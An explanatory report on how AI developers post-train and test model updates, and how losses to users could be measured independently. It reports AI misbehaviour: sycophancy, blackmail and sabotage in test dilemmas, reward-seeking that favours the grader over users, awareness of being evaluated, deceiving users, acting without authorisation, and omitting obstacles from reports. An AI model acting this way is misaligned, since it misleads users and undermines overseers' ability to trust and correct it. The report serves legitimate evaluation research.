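# Who defines success when AI developers evaluate their own post-training, and how users' losses could be measured independently

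## How post-training works and how developers test the result

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train one in two phases. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing and other data. Anthropic describes this as the phase in which its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model acquired its language capabilities. Post-training is all later training. Developers use it to shape how the model behaves as an assistant, including whether it answers a question or merely continues it, how long its answers are, what it refuses, and what tone it takes.

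Developers continue post-training a model after its release and from time to time update it, replacing the version in use with a newer one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, in the year after launching it there in May 2024, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests.) The company that trains a model usually also chooses the tests an update must pass, sets the pass mark and decides what to do when the results disagree. Outsiders who want to know whether an update has made the assistant worse for its users first need to understand how that training and testing work.

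### From text predictor to assistant

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects conversations that contain good answers and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model tends to produce similar answers. OpenAI takes its examples both from people and from existing models. In *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a publicly available base model on about nine million examples from 17 public datasets, covering chat, science, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. Several of those datasets contain answers that other language models wrote, and someone had to decide that those answers were worth copying.

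Reinforcement learning comes next, and it doesn't require example answers for the model to copy. The developer gives the model a prompt and has it write responses, which a scoring procedure, called the reward signal, rates. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats this over many prompts. OpenAI uses several signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. OpenAI notes that the relative weight of these signals shapes the model's final behaviour.

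The weights a developer chooses for accuracy and user approval can determine which answer training favours. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a mistake in it. Answer A points out the mistake and scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval. Answer B praises the plan and scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval. If the developer adds the scores with a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on approval, A gets 0.78 and B gets 0.62, so training pushes the model towards A. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, A gets 0.66 and B gets 0.74, so training pushes it towards B. OpenAI described a similar effect in its early diagnosis of the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. It said that a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

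Reward signals also differ in how easily a model can exploit them. A program can check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right, or whether code passes its tests. Advice and short stories can't be checked this way, so developers use a judge, often another language model. The model in training may then learn to score well with the judge without doing what the developer wanted, which is called reward hacking. Chang and colleagues ordered their eight training stages largely to limit this. Mathematics and programming, which have checkable rewards, came soon after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in their recipe rewards the open-ended answers that a judge prefers, came last, so that the signal easiest to exploit was used for the shortest time.

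Developers commonly train a model by imitation and then by reinforcement, and may repeat the sequence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, finds this pattern in the published recipes of two Chinese open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 and applied reinforcement learning, then repeated both steps, using the best of the model's own outputs for the second round of fine-tuning.

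Every stage changes the same parameters, so a later stage can undo what an earlier one achieved. Developers call it a regression when a new version does something worse than the old one. Chang and colleagues compared nearly every stage with the version it started from, and their results include several possible regressions. The reasoning stage raised the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, by 5.3 points, while scores on two mathematics competitions fell by 2.8 and 2.6. The score on one software-engineering benchmark fell from 67.8 after the stage devoted to coding agents to 65.6 at the end of training. Drops this small may be noise, but the gap in creative writing is harder to dismiss. The finished Amazon model had a win rate of 53.0 per cent, compared with 60.3 per cent for the assistant that the base model's own developer had made from the same starting point. The Amazon model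 did better on every other benchmark they reported, so a novelist and a programmer could reasonably disagree about which assistant is better.

### An update's way to release, as OpenAI described it in 2025

OpenAI's May 2025 post describes how an update moves from training to launch. The company tests a number of small adjustments separately, then combines them into a single candidate model. It runs this model through offline evaluations, which score answers to fixed sets of prompts and need no live users. These evaluations cover mathematics, programming, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats them as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users", and how good a proxy they are depends on how closely the prompts and scoring match what people want from the assistant.

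OpenAI staff also try the model by hand, in sessions they informally call "vibe checks", to catch what automated tests and user trials might miss. The testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec thoroughly, and OpenAI acknowledges that the work involves judgement and taste. They are well placed to notice when a model feels wrong, but they are employees applying the company's own standard, and they know much more about language models than most of the people who will use the update.

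Developers also run safety evaluations. In May 2025, the evaluations that could stop an OpenAI launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It measured hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception too, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches. Models that might be at the frontier of capability got extra checks for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and specialists inside and outside the company tried to provoke them into misbehaving, which is called red teaming.

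Ordinary users join at the last step, the A/B test, in which a small number of them get the new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI compares the two groups using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of usage. This evidence comes from real people doing real tasks, which offline collection can't supply, but it is weak. A thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased someone at that moment, before they had tried the recipe or sent the letter. A side-by-side preference shows which of two answers someone preferred, but not whether either was good. Usage can rise because the assistant helps, or because people need more attempts to get what they want.

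The company then weighs this evidence and decides whether to launch. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to start treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to release some updates first in an "alpha" phase, to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.

### What developers have published since

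That account is a year and a half old, and OpenAI has since added a substantial step. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answers, has a candidate model write new ones, and searches the results for unwanted behaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, stripped of identifying details, and tracked 20 kinds of misconduct, such as lying about the use of tools. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered its forecasts in advance and compared them with what happened after release. Across all the models studied, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be 15 or a little under 7.

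Replaying real conversations improves on hand-written test prompts because the conversations reflect what people bring to the assistant, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside auditors have poorer access to such material. However, the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, and its worst forecasts had much larger errors than the median. It also regenerates only a single answer, with no user to react to it, so it can show that the candidate model fabricated a fact but not that the person who asked would have left without what they needed.

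OpenAI uses this method in its system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the company forecast that, compared with the previous model, disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of answers and disallowed responses on mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the expected increase. It judged that the model remained within its safety bar, which the company sets itself.

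By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described alignment tests that could block a model even from use inside the company. These tests check whether the model respects restrictions and stays within its assigned task. Both system cards also include a test built from conversations in which users flagged a factual error. OpenAI gives these conversations to the new model and counts how often it makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Because users in effect choose the cases, the test can include failures that no test writer had thought of. But it covers only factual errors, so it would miss a complaint that an answer was accurate but useless.

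OpenAI's November 2026 overview of its process, *Managing frontier AI risk*, follows a model from isolated research environments through internal use to public release, and organises each step around containment, alignment, monitoring or protection against misuse. All of these matter to users too, but a model could pass every such test and still have become worse at a particular user's task.

### Changes to the model and changes around it

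ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, are products built around a model. The developer places standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types. A reasoning-effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Serving software stores the conversation, selects which parts of it the model sees again, and returns the answers. The developer can change any of these without any post-training, and the user may notice only that the assistant behaves differently.

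In the spring of 2026, some users complained that Claude had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort as the default | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| A bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions resumed after an hour's idleness | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
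| A system-prompt line capping the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | A 3 per cent drop on one of Anthropic's evaluations |

Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Because each change affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. The instruction limiting length also took effect on the day a new model, Opus 4.7, was released, so anyone who switched that day could not tell the effects of the two apart. Anthropic has since said that it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and that it will more gradually introduce changes that might reduce the quality of answers.

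Changing a system prompt can repair a model's behaviour as well as damage it. In April 2025 OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce its sycophancy, then began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about a day. The Astra system card reports that in deliberately treacherous workplace tasks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol model caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, 18.8 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 8.0 per cent when OpenAI gave the same model a policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval. OpenAI runs many of its published safety tests without the safeguards that surround the model in use. This is sensible if the aim is to examine the model, but the scores then describe a configuration that most users never encounter.

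A measure of users' losses from post-training in particular has to identify which layer is at fault, even though this hardly matters to someone whose work has suffered. Users' reports alone cannot identify the layer, so the measure also needs a dated record of what the developer changed.

### Two kinds of outcome in medicine

Medicine has long distinguished two ways of judging whether a treatment worked. A clinician-rated outcome is a health professional's judgement of the patient's condition, while a patient-reported outcome comes directly from the patient, with nobody else interpreting it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Patient-Focused Drug Development Glossary* notes that clinicians' reports cannot directly assess symptoms known only to the patient, such as the intensity of pain.

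AI developers, like doctors, may judge the results of their own interventions. A doctor can rate a patient's improvement after treatment using visible signs, much as a developer scores a retrained model using prompts and answers. But the conversation often doesn't show what the user was trying to achieve or whether the answer helped. The equivalent of a patient's report would be a user-reported outcome, in which users say what they wanted and whether they got it.

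The comparison with medicine is weaker on what counts as better. A patient usually arrives with an illness, and doctor and patient mostly agree that the aim is to relieve it. The FDA can therefore define clinical benefit in general terms, as a positive effect on how a person feels, functions or survives. Users of an assistant don't share a single aim. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference", and a single score would have the same problem. An update that shortens answers may help a programmer in a hurry but hurt a student who needed the steps, so evaluators using a measure modelled on medicine have to ask users what they wanted before asking whether they got it.

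## How to find the definition of success inside a developer's tests

Developers rarely write down in one place what would make an update a success, but an outsider can reconstruct much of the definition from the system card and the customer announcement that usually accompany a new model. A reader can look for what the developer measured, which results could have stopped the release, who set the pass mark, which older version served as the baseline, and what people do with the assistant that no published test covers. OpenAI's documents from the autumn of 2026 are long and fairly candid, so they are good examples to practice on.

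### Reading a system card and a release post

The contents page is the quickest guide to what the developer measured. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card has chapters on the safety of answers, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions), health, hallucination, alignment, and how well monitors can detect misbehaviour. The release post, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with mathematics, science, software and computer use. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes a task, against 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader needs both documents because the card mostly covers harm and the post mostly covers capability.

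Saving a dated copy is also useful. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed several figures in the Astra post after publishing it on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log, which helps readers track changes. The tests also vary from card to card, so anyone drawing a trend across cards has to check that the test stayed the same. For deceptive interactions with users, the September card has one test of deception in coding and one with a broken search tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for a smaller October update, has a test called "Blocker Deception" that the September card doesn't list.

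Working out which tests can block a release is harder, because a table of scores looks the same whether or not they can. Sometimes the developer says so, as OpenAI does when it describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for GPT-6 Astra. Otherwise, the release decision can offer evidence. If a company released a model despite a worse score, a drop of that size was not enough to block it. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 despite forecasting that it would produce slightly more disallowed sexual content. An improved score doesn't help, because outsiders can't tell what the company would have done with a bad one.

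Whoever runs a test may not be the one who sets the pass mark. The Astra card has sections on external evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models. Outside testers like these can write the tasks and score the answers, but the developer still decides what score is good enough for a launch. A careful reader will therefore note separately who wrote the test, who or what scored it, and who set the pass mark.

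The baseline needs the same care. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement in the model, but OpenAI ran Sol without its production safeguards, on tasks chosen to provoke this behaviour, so the 48 per cent doesn't describe ordinary use. OpenAI also based the test on a known failure, which a developer is more likely to have fixed than one picked at random.

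A developer that compares each version only with the one before can also miss a gradual decline. Suppose it treats any fall of up to 2 points as noise. Six updates that each lose 1.5 points of warmth would all pass, but together they would lower the assistant's score by 9 points. OpenAI guards against this for jailbreaks by testing new models on jailbreaks that testers found in earlier periods. A developer could do the same with tasks that users valued in older versions.

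The final item, the list of uses that no test covers, has to start from what people do with the assistant, because the documents can't supply it. A person, or preferably a group, writes down what they used the assistant for last week and, for each task, looks for a published score that would have fallen if the assistant had done it worse. Someone who writes fiction, practises Spanish and talks through family quarrels would find few such scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). Its headings cover professional outputs, computer use and web design, code style, cybersecurity, safety and alignment, and pricing. OpenAI may well test conversation and fiction privately, since its offline evaluations in 2025 included chat and personality. But users can't learn anything from an unpublished score, or know whether a bad one would have mattered to the developer.

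### One update, three verdicts

For example, this kind of reading might show that a developer's suite averages scores for correctness, safety and brevity but leaves out warmth and variety. If an update then changed those five qualities by +4, +3, +2, −6 and −5 points respectively, whether it succeeded would depend on how much weight each quality gets.

| Weighting | Correctness (+4) | Safety (+3) | Brevity (+2) | Warmth (−6) | Variety (−5) | Result |
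|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's suite | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| User who cares equally about warmth and variety, and nothing else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −5.5 |
| Equal average of all five | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | −0.4 |

In this example, the developer can truthfully announce an improvement of 3 points even though the user is right to complain of a serious loss, and nobody has measured anything wrongly or hidden a result.

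Most people's weights lie somewhere between those two. If someone gives a total weight of *w* to the three tested qualities (correctness, safety and brevity), split evenly, and the remaining 1 − *w* to warmth and variety, the update is worth 3*w* − 5.5(1 − *w*) to them, which is zero when *w* is about 0.65. People who put more than about 65 per cent of the weight on the tested qualities gain from the update, and everyone else loses. An equal average of all five qualities puts 60 per cent of the weight on the tested ones, so its result is slightly negative.

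The equal average isn't neutral, because it assumes that a point of warmth matters as much as a point of correctness, and whoever built the scale decides how big a point is. If the designer had used a warmth scale half as long, the −6 would have been −3, the equal average would have been +0.2, and the same update would have passed. So the five separate changes are more useful to an outsider than any total.

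Adding tests of warmth and variety wouldn't change the decision either if the developer only tracked the new scores, because the release would still depend on the +3. With a floor, such as a rule that no quality may fall by more than 4 points, this update would fail on both warmth and variety, however much it gained elsewhere.

### Why training and testing can miss the same thing

Developers often decide what to test using the same document that guides their training. For OpenAI this is the Model Spec, and for Anthropic it is *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) present as a detailed description of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. According to Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), the standard way to use such a document is to fine-tune the model on demonstrations of behaviour that fits it. OpenAI also rewards the model in training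 for following the Model Spec, and its hands-on testers have internalised the same document.

This is reasonable, because a company that has stated its aims ought to check whether it met them. But checking a model against the aims can't show that the aims left something out. If the specification doesn't mention variety, nobody collects training examples that protect it or writes a test for it. An update can then make the assistant's stories all sound alike and still pass every test.

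A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether training and tests share a source. Suppose training neglects one in five of the qualities users care about. If other people wrote the tests independently and also overlooked one in five, training and testing would both miss only one in 25. If the tests instead came from the same specification as the training and inherited all its omissions, both would miss one in five, and the tests would detect none of the neglect.

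Developers can also use the same measure in training and testing. For its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as a reward signal and in the A/B test that helped decide the launch. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably earn them, so good ratings in the test were weaker evidence than they seemed. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for it. A written principle does little for users until somebody tests whether models follow it and the results can affect decisions.

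Li and colleagues trained models on documents discussing a specification before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. This suggests that fine-tuning examples can leave much about a model's values undetermined. Tests that closely resemble those examples might give the two models the same score.

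### When training targets the test

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic measured what happens when a developer trains directly on cases like those in its test. The study mainly used older models, including Claude Sonnet 4. The test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it had a strong goal and could reach it unethically, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22 per cent of cases on average.

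The researchers first generated dilemmas similar in structure to the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation, and fine-tuned the model on them. The rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new transcripts using temporary instructions that led the model to explain the ethics of its choice. Training on these brought the rate down to about 3 per cent, and nearly tripling the amount of data brought it to about 1 per cent.

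Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on the team's held-out automated audits, although the test result alone would have made the problem look solved. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it in general. Anthropic had seen some of this in a real product, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on synthetic dilemmas of this sort, the model had a near-zero blackmail rate, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

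A quite different training set, made up of conversations in which the assistant gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, did better. The model itself had nothing to gain and no action to take in these conversations. Three million tokens (word fragments) of them matched the improvement from about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and also improved results on a broader alignment assessment. The effects of training can therefore extend beyond the test, but a developer can only find out whether they have by keeping some tests clearly separate from the training data.

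The team also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used to score answers in reinforcement learning. This worked even worse than keeping the transcripts in which the assistant resisted. They suspect that the preference model, like Claude, had a poor grasp of appropriate behaviour in these situations. If so, it couldn't correct Claude because it had the same blind spot.

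Kutasov and colleagues studied misconduct, not usefulness, so their percentages are not estimates of how much warmth or variety an update loses. Anthropic also wrote both the tests and the held-out audits. The general lesson still applies to usefulness. If a developer notices a complaint, writes a test for it and trains on similar cases, the score may improve much more than the thing users complained about.

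### When the model learns what the grader wants

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because a model rewarded for high scores may come to act on what it has learned about the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what users want, such a model behaves exactly like one that serves users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell the two apart by creating cases where the grader rewards something other than what users want.

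They began with harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to build a list in one compact expression or with an explicit loop. They took two copies of the same model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and manuals. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred the compact form and users who preferred loops. For the other, the researchers reversed the preferences. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each used the compact form:

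gap = rate when the grader favours it and users don't − rate when users favour it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to describe two parties who disagree. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others would share it, so the results did not show which party a model was trying to please. To check the method, the researchers trained separate models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap indicated the right party each time.

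The researchers mainly tested checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, both against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Behavior changed comparatively little across checkpoints when the researchers left out the grader and set users, leadership and a fictional European law against one another.

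They also tested a moral choice, in which the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that valued honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership valued finishing the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
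|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later checkpoint kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. A developer that tested it only under those conditions could reasonably have called it honest.

These checkpoints came from a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so they are not the o3 that customers used. The upward trend varied between evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues could not rule out that some feature of the documents made the models favour one party. Even so, the study is a reason to discount a high score when the test's grader resembles the one used in training.

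Recent models may also recognise when they are being tested. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and users as an evaluation and submitted the code that users would prefer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. This is also a problem for outside testers if their prompts look like tests. It affects people doing their own work less, which is one advantage of asking them.

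### The developer's case for judging its own work

The developer is still the best available judge in several respects, because it knows how it trained the model. When Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in tests, Kutasov and colleagues could trace the problem largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no examples of tool use. They tested that explanation by training models with and without various kinds of data. An outsider with access only to the finished assistant could have documented the blackmail but would have had to guess at the cause.

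The developer also sees harms that no single user can see. If a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, a person who has 20 conversations a week would meet it about once in ten years, while a company that serves hundreds of millions of people would meet it constantly. In other cases, the user wants the harmful answer. Someone who gets instructions for an attack will be satisfied with them, so a test suite weighted only by users' satisfaction would score that answer as a success.

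Users want incompatible things from a single model, so someone has to choose its default behaviour. The company, not the people who pressed thumbs-up, answers for that choice to customers, regulators and courts. OpenAI took this view after the April 2025 episode, writing that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

This argument depends largely on developers acting on bad results, and OpenAI has acted on some to its own disadvantage. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused certain frontier training for two weeks, tightened its controls and alignment thresholds, and held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. In September 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported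 that the model was to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported the company's confirmation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model had become less lazy but had regressed on deception and on seeking authorisation. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Users would care about both losses, so safety tests, and not only usefulness tests, can serve the public. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade off", in this instance between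 staying within scope and persisting when a task gets difficult. OpenAI decided that more persistence did not make up for less honesty and restraint. Many users would probably agree, but the company decided how much each quality counted, and users who mainly wanted a less lazy assistant had to wait.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were worse than GPT-6 Astra in one respect, and released them. It wrote in its November post that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

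This is probably the best single example in the developer's favour. Suppose an accountant asks for a summary of three spreadsheets, and the model can't open one of them. It gives a tidy summary of the other two with no warning. A survey that afternoon would find the accountant pleased, and would miss the loss until somebody found the gap. A developer who had removed the file on purpose as a test would catch the omission at once. OpenAI also published the result when it could have withheld it.

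The two releases show that a developer's own tests can detect losses that matter to users, and that the results can override a launch plan. They don't show which losses are enough to stop a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because it wasn't straight with users about its actions, but two months later released a model that was in one respect less forthcoming than its predecessor. The second lapse may have been milder, or easier to correct with instructions. To judge that, an outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests and the threshold OpenAI applied. OpenAI could act on GPT-6.1's dishonesty because it had already decided to measure honesty, so neither decision is evidence about warmth, variety or any other quality for which the company may have had no test.

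## Updates in which users noticed what the developer's tests missed

In at least five well-documented episodes since April 2025, users have complained about a loss that the developer's tests had missed or that the developer had judged acceptable. Two involve OpenAI's GPT-4o, two involve Anthropic's Claude, and one involves Apertus, an open model built by Swiss public institutions. These episodes call for different remedies. A new test helps if nobody had measured the loss, but not if the developer had measured it and shipped the update anyway.

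### GPT-4o's sycophantic update, April 2025

The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 combined several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory from earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later suspected that together they had made the model sycophantic. Testing changes one at a time can't reveal an effect that appears only when they are combined, so catching such an effect depended heavily on the tests of the finished candidate.

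The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose the update. Engineers made many versions, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users. People preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

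The employees who tried the model by hand were less happy. OpenAI says some felt it was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific concern. Their sources said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate the user and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the company had identified the problem as sycophancy before launch. On either account, it gave favourable figures from real users more weight than some employees' impressions.

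Users complained right away. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea uncritically and even supported delusions and destructive plans. One user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The people who complain loudest aren't a random sample, and most users may well have liked the update, as the A/B test suggested. But OpenAI also found that the model was fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and users can enjoy such answers and still be worse off.

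OpenAI began rolling back the update three days after finishing the rollout, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. The company kept the March version because it didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August, so if their report is right, a milder form of the problem lasted more than four months.

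OpenAI concluded that launching had been the wrong call, and promised six reforms. Outsiders can check some of them.

| Promise of May 2025 | Public evidence since |
|---|---|
| Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch | Carried out for deception, which contributed to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision did not concern personality |
| Offer some updates first to volunteers, in an "alpha" phase | No mention in the release notes up to August 2026 |
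| Give hands-on testing more weight | Outsiders can't tell |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Carried out for sycophancy by August 2025 |
| Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | Partly carried out, with new tests that include emotional reliance |
| Announce even subtle updates, and list their known limitations | Announcements of small changes are now common, but lists of limitations are not |

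OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) provides the best evidence of reform. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so some of this improvement may come from training towards the test. The live results are more reassuring. In early A/B tests, OpenAI measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers and found 69 per cent less of it among free users and 75 per cent less among paying ones. A test like this could have revealed the problem in April, and it was feasible by then, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

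OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests the company added when it updated the default model in October 2025. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update and reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its standards for users in distress.

OpenAI has kept its communication promise less well. Its *Model Release Notes* listed known limitations for two releases in June 2025, but the 2026 entries for updates to the everyday "Instant" model describe improvements in tone and clarity without mentioning what might have become worse. Users still have to find that out by using the updated model.

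### Three infrastructure bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

In both Claude episodes, the faults were in the software and settings around the model, and Anthropic did not retrain the model itself. The episodes are therefore relevant only to how well a developer's tests detect losses that users can notice, and are not evidence that post-training harms users.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's account of the first episode. From 5 August, a routing bug sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made it far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. A second bug appeared on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese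 characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. At about the same time, a change to the code that picks the next word exposed a fault in a compiler (a program that translates code for the chips), which sometimes caused the system to drop the most likely word from consideration.

Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison's blog post *Anthropic*, 2025). One reason was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If it breaks a program and then repairs it, it gets full marks on a test that scores only the finished program, even though the user had to wait for the repair.

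A small fault can also go unnoticed in an average score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 80 per cent right. Chance would typically move the score by about 1.3 points from one set of questions to another. If 0.8 per cent of the questions went to the wrong servers and the model failed all of them, the score would fall by only 0.64 points, which would be unlikely to prompt an investigation.

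The misrouting affected users unevenly, however. The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages probably went there too. One person could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. The complaints were confusing because each bug had different symptoms on different hardware. The compiler fault was especially hard to pin down because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the fault could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Privacy rules also kept engineers from freely reading conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

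Anthropic fixed the routing logic on 4 September, 30 days after the routing bug began, and took about two more weeks to apply the fix everywhere. Complaints had jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

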